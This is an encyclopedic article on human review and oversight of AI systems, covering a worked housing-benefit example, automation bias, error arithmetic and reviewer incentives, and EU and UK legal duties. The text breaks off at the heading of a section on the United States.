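# Human Review of AI Outputs and Training Data, and Oversight of Deployed AI by the People It Affects

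## What human review and oversight by affected people involve

Human review of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check an AI system's outputs or training data and correct the errors they find. Oversight by affected people means that those whose lives the system changes help with this checking or help decide whether and how an organisation uses the system. Many laws and company policies rely on one or the other. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The idea is older than today's AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the "human in the loop" to three fields that gave people different jobs: in aviation, the human had to prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, the human had to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, people supplied labels and feedback.

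### A benefits tool from training to use

In an invented example, a city receives about 4,000 applications for housing benefit a month, and its investigators have time to look closely at 200. The city buys a tool to pick the 200. One part of the tool gives each application a risk score. The company that built the tool, called the developer, trained this part on ten years of the city's old files, each of which a caseworker had labelled "correct" or "overpaid". The other part is a language model that reads the applicant's letters and payslips and writes a half-page summary. The city is called the deployer because it uses the tool.

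The language model learned in two stages. Its makers first trained it on an enormous collection of text, called a training corpus, repeatedly adjusting it to get better at predicting the next word. A model gets its grammar and most of its facts from this stage, along with some of the text's errors and prejudices. In the second stage, paid raters compared pairs of answers and marked the better one, and the makers adjusted the model towards the kind of answer that raters preferred. Developers now add other exercises at this stage, including some that a computer can mark, but human feedback remains common, as Mitchell and colleagues note. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in AI increasingly come from such refinement after the initial training.

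People can review the system at several points. Before training, a reviewer can read the old files and might notice that investigators spent most of those ten years in two districts, so nearly all the known overpayments come from there. A reviewer can also reassess a few hundred files labeled "overpaid", because some caseworkers may have used that label for the office's own clerical errors.

Once the tool is running, a caseworker can open a flagged application before the flag has any effect, and may find that the summary lists a monthly wage as weekly, making the applicant's income look four times as high. A manager can check the monthly totals for patterns that caseworkers are unlikely to notice in individual files. Suppose 60 of the 200 flags fall on a district with a tenth of the applicants. If eight caseworkers share the flags equally, each sees only seven or eight from that district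 among 25, but the totals make the imbalance clear. After a decision, the applicant can appeal, and someone at the city must review the case again, considering the applicant's own account of the facts. A panel of claimants can also meet every few months to hear how the tool has worked and to object.

Checks on training data and checks on outputs catch different faults. If caseworkers labelled thousands of office mistakes as overpayments, the tool will flag applications that resemble those files. A reviewer (the person assigned to check the tool's outputs) who compares a new flag with the old records will find that they agree, so someone has to reopen the old files to see the fault. The misread payslip, by contrast, left no trace in the training data, so a person could read every old file without learning how the tool would treat that document.

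A reviewer of flags also never sees the 3,800 applications that the tool did not flag. To check those, the city needs a sample audit, in which someone draws finished cases at random, flagged or not, decides each one again from the evidence, and uses the results to estimate the overall error rate. American unemployment insurance has had such an audit for decades, covering decisions whether or not a computer was involved. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, every state draws random samples each week. These total at least 360 paid claims a year in the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 in the others, plus 150 of each of three kinds of denial. Trained investigators work through each claim again and record the cause of any error and who was responsible. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26*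 (2025) gave states instructions for the 2025 round.

A random sample of 480 cases is large enough to estimate the overall error rate. If a tenth of decisions are wrong, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate. Estimates for any one neighbourhood or group are less reliable because they rest on fewer cases. The American figures for 2024 are also incomplete because investigators closed about half of the sampled denials without interviewing the claimant, compared with about a fifth of the sampled payments.

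### In the loop and on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person approves or decides. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The paper compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. A mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop, however routine it has become, while a period in which someone may veto counts as on the loop.

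If a flag stops a payment after two days unless a caseworker cancels it, a city applicant whose caseworker is off sick is left without money for rent. The payment would continue if the flag had no effect until a caseworker confirmed it.

A person on the loop does not have to watch the system live. Baum and Laux count weekly or monthly audits as on-the-loop review with a delay, which can change later decisions but not the one already made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, human over the loop, for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, which would describe the city's manager. AI agents carry out a task through a series of actions, so a person can exercise oversight at more points. The possibilities in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) include approving the plan, confirming a transaction, interrupting the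 work midway and inspecting the result.

Delayed review can be dispiriting work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week the tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations between an AI learning assistant and students on a statistics course. The feedback went into the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, even after the researchers had redesigned the screens. Eight tutors on one course are a small sample, but their complaint follows from the arrangement, since each conversation is over before a tutor reviews it.

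### What oversight is supposed to achieve

A position in or on the loop only gives a person the chance to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a problem does not count as overseeing the system; an organisation has to assign the job and train people for it. Success is measured by how likely and how severe harm is, so a high count of signed files is not evidence that oversight works.

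Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight halts or changes single outputs before they do harm. In the city this is the caseworker with the flagged file.
- Systemic oversight draws on many cases to change the system, or the organisation around it. The manager who sees the 60 flags and has the developer retrain the tool is working here.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order the retraining of a model.

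They also name three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to override wrong outputs and keep correct ones well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who changes every output will catch every error but still fall short of synergy, because changes to correct outputs are wrongful overrides.

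Handing a case over to a person depends on the system stopping when it should. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an ideal case, in which a welfare tool alerts a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. But the EDPS warns that automated systems are often bad at detecting their own limits and may continue anyway.

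The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it helped them identify a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the framework helps people find gaps in a plan, but the exercise did not test whether oversight planned this way prevents more harm.

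Nominal review exists on paper but does not change outcomes. The reviewer may lack time, information or authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

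### Automation bias and fading skill

A reviewer with enough time, information and authority can still make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

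In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an early experiment in which 80 undergraduates worked at a simulated flight display and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into a red zone. Some of them had an automated aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent on six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, but the aid did damage in the cases where it failed, and those are the cases for which an organisation appoints a reviewer. The students had only two five-minute practice runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over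 to experienced staff.

Loss of skill is a problem that develops more slowly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation in industrial plants and aircraft takes over the routine work and leaves operators to watch and to step in when something goes wrong. People keep skills by using them, so an operator who has only watched for a long time is out of practice, and has to take over just when the plant is behaving oddly and requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the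 greatest investment in operator training.

A caseworker who reads every application learns what an ordinary one looks like. After some years of reading only flagged applications, the caseworker would probably lose that sense, and new recruits would never acquire it. The half-hour limit applies less clearly here, because caseworkers read files rather than watch a dial. Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony holds for people who supervise AI agents, though they describe the evidence as emerging.

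### Who counts as affected

Affected people are those whose lives change because of an AI system's outputs, whether or not they use the system. In the city, the caseworkers are users, and the engineers and welfare lawyers are experts. The applicants are usually neither, and the same is true of their children, who also lose if the rent goes unpaid. With a chatbot, the user and the affected person are often the same. *Going public* (2023) describes a broad definition in recent research that includes everyone affected by a system's use, particularly groups for whom AI may deepen existing injustice.

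Organisations often consult others in place of the people affected. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) is a study of a city's public register of algorithms. The researchers recruited municipal staff as direct stakeholders, and the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations as indirect ones. Gaube and colleagues place affected people, along with the system and its users, in the layer that overseers monitor, not among the overseers.

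The argument for hearing directly from affected people is that they know things that are not in the file. An applicant knows that the employer corrected the payslip a week later, and knows the effects of a month without money. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The story relies on the account of the programme's technical director, but it shows the kind of fact an expert reviewer would have had no reason to look for.

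Affected people can see only part of what an automated system does. The EDPS points out that they may not know such a system judged them at all. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) stresses that most lack the technical knowledge that would help them make an informed judgement. Asking them early does not solve the problem, because a system's effects often appear only after long use, according to *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024). Each applicant also sees only their own case, so they cannot see the 60 flags in one district any more than the caseworker can. And hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour.

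### Consultation and a binding say

Arnstein's article ranks citizen participation in American urban programmes on a ladder of eight rungs, by how much power residents have to determine the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to "educate" or "cure" residents, which Arnstein did not count as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called them tokenism because residents may speak, and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents hold power of their own only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

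Philadelphia reached the partnership rung. Residents there rejected a weak advisory role and negotiated five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff. They also gained a kind of veto, because no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and the two sides had settled any differences. Federal law still left the final decision to the council.

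The claimants' panel could have almost any level of influence. If officials present the monthly totals, take minutes and carry on as before, the panel is only being consulted, and the city may ignore its views. The panel has a binding say, meaning the power to stop or change the system, if the city's rules require the tool to be switched off when the panel votes against it. *The Right to AI* (2025) places ordinary AI practice at the level of informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) is also critical of user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports that create no enforceable right of influence.

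Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither residents nor officials are a single bloc. The ladder also ranks power rather than results. The Denver residents changed the plan even though they were only on the consultation rung, and a panel with a veto could still use it badly.

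## When checking can reduce errors: arithmetic and incentives

Review removes some errors and adds others through wrongful overrides, and a short calculation shows when it removes more than it adds.

### A model of review

Let a system produce N outputs, of which a share e are wrong, and let a reviewer look at every one. The reviewer notices a share c of the errors, which is the catch rate. Noticing an error does not always put it right, so let a be the probability that a caught error ends up corrected. The reviewer also turns a share f of the correct outputs into wrong ones, which is the wrongful override rate. The number of errors left after review is

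N·e·(1 − c·a) + N·(1 − e)·f

The first term counts the system's errors that survive, and the second counts the reviewer's own. Without review there would be N·e errors, so review breaks even when

c·a·e = f·(1 − e)

and reduces errors only when the left side is larger.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, catches 60% of the errors, gets 90% of those corrected, and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs. Catch rates in experiments have varied widely.

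| Error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 540 | 90 | 550 |
| 2% | 200 | 108 | 98 | 190 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 27 | 99.5 | 122.5 |

At an error rate of 2%, checking 10,000 items reduces the number of errors from 200 to about 190. At 0.5%, it raises the number from 50 to about 122. The reviewer is just as accurate in both cases, but at the lower rate the errors they fix are outnumbered by the ones they introduce into correct items. Checking reduces errors only when the error rate is above about 1.8%.

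In the review at 0.5%, even a reviewer who caught and corrected all 50 errors would introduce about 100 new ones, leaving more errors than before. Fewer wrongful overrides would help a great deal. If a second person had to confirm each change and this cut f to 0.1%, about 33 errors would remain, provided the second person did not also block good corrections.

The model also shows that the rates of catching and correcting errors affect the result only through their product. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates American food benefits with the roles reversed, so that an AI system flags errors and people correct them. In the main case, each step succeeds 80% of the time. When staff reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if either rate was lowered to 60%, and 21 reached it if either was raised to 100%.

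Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If an uncorrected system error does harm M and a wrongful override does harm W, review is worthwhile when c·a·e·M > f·(1 − e)·W. At the 0.5% error rate, the reviewer removes 27 errors and adds 99.5, so review is still worthwhile if a system error is at least 3.7 times as harmful as a wrongful override. That could easily be true of the city's benefits tool, where a wrong flag may leave a family without rent money and a wrongly cleared file costs the city one overpayment.

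### What the result depends on

The surprising row of the table assumes that f stays at 1% while the system improves, but it need not. Signal detection theory treats a person's ability to tell signal from noise and their readiness to call something a signal as separate quantities. A reviewer who intervenes on weaker suspicion catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best threshold for intervening depends on the benefit or harm of each outcome. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and corrections are reliable, a reviewer should change an output only when it is more likely wrong than right. A reviewer who followed this rule and judged the odds accurately would override less as the system improved, and would not make the results worse on average.

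People often fall short of that. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on detecting lies, participants saw the verdicts of a model that was right about 90% of the time, but their final judgements were right only 76% of the time. They must therefore have reversed at least 16% of the model's correct verdicts. Lie detection is an unfavourable case, because people are known to be poor at it.

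Two other assumptions affect the table's results in opposite directions. A better system's remaining errors may be subtler, which would lower c too and make review less effective than the table shows. But the table counts only the outputs under review, so it leaves out the benefit to later outputs when the reviewer's corrections reveal a fault that the developer then repairs.

The table also leaves out the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) includes it in a model where repairs always succeed, so there are no wrongful overrides. Suppose a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up if it slips through. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective, which is 5/(600 − 10). Above that threshold, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time lets through defects in the same 0.85% of drafts however good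 the AI is, so a better AI saves time without making the finished work more accurate. This result is exact only under a particular formula for how searching finds defects, and approximate under others.

Workers who overrate the AI check too little. In the same example, someone who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of what it is can save about 12 minutes of working time per task but lose 33.5 minutes once the extra defects are counted. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When told an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used one AI model following explicit instructions about costs, so it is weak evidence about people.

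### How many checks it takes to see a rare fault

An organisation that wants to know which side of break-even it is on has to estimate its error rate, and rare faults take many checks to find. If a fault affects a share p of outputs, one random check misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that probability must be 5%:

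(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. A fault that occurs in one output in 100 takes about 300 checks, and a fault that occurs in one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The minimum in most American states' unemployment audits is 480 payments a year. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take more than six years.

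The rule also works in reverse. If n checks turn up nothing, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than 3/n of outputs. Drug safety staff use it this way for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked. A reviewer who notices only a share c of faults needs 3/(p·c) checks, which is 5,000 for the one-in-1,000 fault if c is 60%. In Lijo's example, a worker can safely stop checking only after 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect, all of the same kind as the drafts that will go unchecked.

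The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the collection, so the same 3,000 are enough for a million benefit files or a training corpus of billions of documents. But finding one faulty item does not locate the others, and an overall sample can easily miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose the tool misreads half the applications from day labourers, who make up one applicant in 1,000. An auditor sampling from all applications needs about 6,000 checks to find the problem, while one sampling only from day labourers needs about six.

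### Why reviewers stop looking

The catch rate, treated so far as fixed for each reviewer, also depends on how hard the reviewer looks. Suppose a proper check takes effort worth k to the reviewer, and the employer pays a bonus for each error caught. A check finds an error with probability e·c, so checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the bonus is at least k/(e·c). If k is $1 and c is 60%, the bonus has to be about $83 when 2% of outputs are wrong and $333 when 0.5% are.

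A large bonus need not be expensive if the employer seldom pays it. At $333 per error caught, the employer pays for three catches in every 1,000 outputs, or $1 per output, the same as at the higher error rate. But if the employer can see only whether the finished output is right, and not who caught which errors, it has to pay the bonus for every correct output. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who does nothing delivers 99.5% correct outputs, and one who checks carefully and fixes every error caught delivers 99.8%. For that difference to repay $1 of effort, the bonus must be $333 per correct output, and the employer pays it on nearly every output. Getting $10,000 worth of effort on 10,000 outputs would then cost about $3.3 million.

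In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton School, described what they called the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), they found that when an employer pays for accuracy and the AI is nearly always right, a rational reviewer can rely on the AI instead of checking its work, and the pay needed to prevent this grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. Yin and colleagues treat this result as a special case of a more general theorem. In their model, the employer cannot see how much effort the reviewer makes. More effort raises the chance of correcting an AI error, but each extra bit is harder for the reviewer and achieves less. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs, and the reviewer values each dollar equally, the expected pay per output must be at least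 C/e, where e is the AI's error rate and C depends on how much effort the employer wants.

Yin and colleagues prove that pay must still grow without limit under any rule that rewards accuracy alone, though the growth may be slower. Such rules include bonuses for a high overall score, rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, and random spot checks. Spot checks do not prevent this growth because an output drawn at random is almost certainly right whether or not anyone reviewed it.

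The proof assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and care only about money and effort. It also assumes that pay cannot fall below zero, and the result depends heavily on this. An employer who could fine the reviewer $333 for each error that got through would need to offer less than $2 an output in basic pay. Few employers could fine a clerk that much, but the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit also gives reviewers a reason to check, as does professional pride. A summary of Bastani and Cachon's work from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That seems plausible for dull, repetitive checking, but the theorem does not test it.

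Because of this cost, a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In that model, an employer who needs a person to keep gathering information is more likely to leave the decision to that person and to invest less in the AI's reliability. According to the Wharton summary, a firm could also delay adoption, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. On the table's figures, relying on the AI alone would be the better choice at an error rate of 0.5% if both kinds of error did equal harm.

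Checking effort may also drop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the basic model, partial delegation never beats the best all-or-nothing choice, so a slight change in the worker's skill or in the AI can move a worker from careful checking to none. This choice is sensible given the worker's personal loss from a failure, but the institution loses more from a failure and ends up worse off.

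AI can also change who volunteers to review. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) presents a model of academic peer review in which people who would otherwise decline to review a paper accept because an AI can produce a passable report. The journal gets more reviewers, but their average effort falls. Accepting a review and relying on AI becomes less attractive when its use is more likely to be detected.

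### Planted errors and audits

Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in a small, random share of the AI's outputs and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Reviewers cannot tell which outputs contain planted errors without checking, so they have a reason to check them all. If 2% of outputs contain planted errors, a bonus of about $83 compensates a reviewer for $1 of effort per output, and the employer spends about $10,000 on bonuses for 10,000 outputs, however rarely the AI errs by itself. In simulations, the scheme matched the statistical precision of the alternatives for roughly 80% less money with survey data and 70% less with protein data. The simulated reviewers behaved as the model assumes, so these results do not show whether real reviewers would respond the same way.

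The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. An employer can reuse the AI's past mistakes, but needs a stock of them. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer must also remove it before it does harm.

A more serious gap is that reviewers in this model never spoil a correct output. Someone who earns money only by finding errors has a reason to change anything doubtful, which would raise f. At low error rates, whether review helps at all depends on f. To discourage needless changes, the employer could also test reviewers on outputs known to be correct and deduct part of the bonus when they change one. Such tests also measure c and f directly. Two hundred planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate to within about seven percentage points.

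An ordinary audit can restore the link between pay and effort if the auditor records whether the AI's original answer was wrong, because the employer can then reward reviewers only for correcting errors. But at an error rate of 0.5%, an auditor has to redo an average of 200 outputs to find one wrong answer.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Pay is only one reason why a reviewer might fail to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet for oversight to reduce risk:

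- Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that the office ignores by default. For a tool that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard the ranking may be enough.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
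- Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. A badly sleep-deprived person lacks it, and so may anyone whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. An admissions overseer who deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions and still do harm.

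In the model above, causal power mostly determines a, while knowledge and self-control affect both c and f. Intentions affect everything, since a reviewer may not want to catch the errors. Sterz and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree, but their argument is conceptual and they don't measure how much harm follows when a condition is weak. They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an organisation cannot fairly hold a reviewer responsible for a risk the reviewer had no power to reduce.

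Measures that support one condition can weaken another. Having to justify decisions may make a reviewer more attentive. But if every override requires a written report, a reviewer who senses that an output is wrong but cannot easily say why may let it stand. A hiring manager who must both choose the strongest candidates and correct the tool's unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. Time pressure first reduces the reviewer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, removes their causal power because the chance to intervene passes before they can act.

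### When output grows faster than reviewing capacity

Reviewers run short of time as the volume of outputs grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewer time available. A team with 500 hours a month can review 10,000 outputs at three minutes each. If the system starts producing 20,000 a month, the team can give each one 90 seconds or leave half unread. Either way, it catches a smaller share of the errors. The organisation may not notice, because its records contain only the errors that reviewers caught.

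Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. The number of applications can also jump suddenly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Software teams also have limited time to review code written by AI agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reports of how much code passes a human check do not show how closely anyone read it.

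If the load grows by a constant percentage each year and hiring adds a constant number of reviewers, the load will eventually exceed what they can review. With load growing 30% a year and no further hiring, doubling the staff delays this by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains, which is why Naito favours limits on how much anyone may submit. The argument applies to fields such as patents, court filings and peer review, where anyone can submit and no mechanical test can settle whether the work is correct. A hospital whose AI reads scans for a fixed number of patients may well keep up. Naito has not fitted the model to any institution's data, and if reviewing capacity also grows by a percentage each year, the load overtakes it only by growing faster.

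A cheaper response is to review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of a system with 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, a filter might select 1,000 outputs that contain 40 of the errors. The same reviewer would correct about 22 of those and introduce about ten, leaving about 38 errors across all the outputs, whereas reviewing everything left about 122. The reviewer's work would fall by nine-tenths. The bonus needed to keep the reviewer looking would also fall, because 4% of the selected outputs are wrong, compared with 0.5% of all outputs. These gains depend on the filter. Naito objects that an AI filter adds its own errors, while a human filter uses up the time it was supposed to save. The ten errors the filter missed would also be hard to find, since an auditor would need to check well over 2,000 of the remaining 9,000 outputs at random to be 95% sure of seeing even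 one.

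## Legal duties of human review and the record of courts and investigations

Laws on human review usually require a person to take part, and some specify the training and authority that person needs. The main European, British and American rules do not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a limit on how often they may wrongly override an output, so an organisation can comply without measuring whether its reviewers remove more errors than they add.

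### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

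Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it does not describe the human reviewer. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every refusal without reading it. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance does not specify how long a proper review takes.

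Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that the person must invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) compared the two readings. If the article is only a right to be invoked, it does not protect an applicant who never learns that a computer made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition.

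Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

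The AI Act specifies in more detail what reviewers need, and it divides the duty between developers and deployers. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret an output, override it and stop the system. For most remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The deployer may otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

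The AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still contains the wording on reviewers' competence and authority. The Omnibus also replaced a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning.

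Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will achieve much as written. A developer could treat it as a duty to print a warning in the manual. Deployers control several known causes of the bias, such as workload and the working environment, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the duty into Article 26.

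Proving a breach would be hard because a single bad decision rarely shows bias and experiments on a live workplace are expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. The parties may also disagree about which outputs were wrong. Suppose a hiring tool's developer regards results as unfair when women's selection rate falls below 80% of men's. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which is below the developer's threshold. The overseer may still judge the result fair, since one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

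### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the Act's data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. A decision counts as solely automated under the amended British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make significant decisions this way in most cases, provided they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions using sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted.

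The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, though ministers may define it by regulation. The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is more specific than anything in the EU texts. The reviewer must:

- look at the decision while it can still change, before the organisation applies it to the person;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
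- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The duty of human review applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. A human resources manager meets it by reviewing the clocking-in data before issuing a lateness warning. Designing the system does not count as review, because it happens long before any individual case arises.

This is a demand for a human in the loop, as defined earlier. British law distinguishes this from review after a decision, and the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* warns organisations not to confuse the two. People can request later review as a safeguard once a solely automated decision has been made, whereas human involvement beforehand takes the decision out of these rules altogether. An employer therefore has a reason to exaggerate a weak reviewer's influence over the decision.

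The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that many employers who automate parts of their hiring are probably making solely automated decisions. Some had classed their tools as only decision support, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a conflict between speed and review that was sharpest when employers rejected people. One company received about 10,000 applications for 100 roles, and reading each one properly would take up much of the time the software was supposed to save. The regulator studied procedures and did not measure how many candidates lost a job they should have had.

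The guidance was open for comment until 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). In mid-August Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) still described it as a draft, to be followed in 2027 by a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. Breaches can already bring fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. Even if the final version is similar to the draft, a reviewer could satisfy every criterion and still miss most of the errors.

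### The United States

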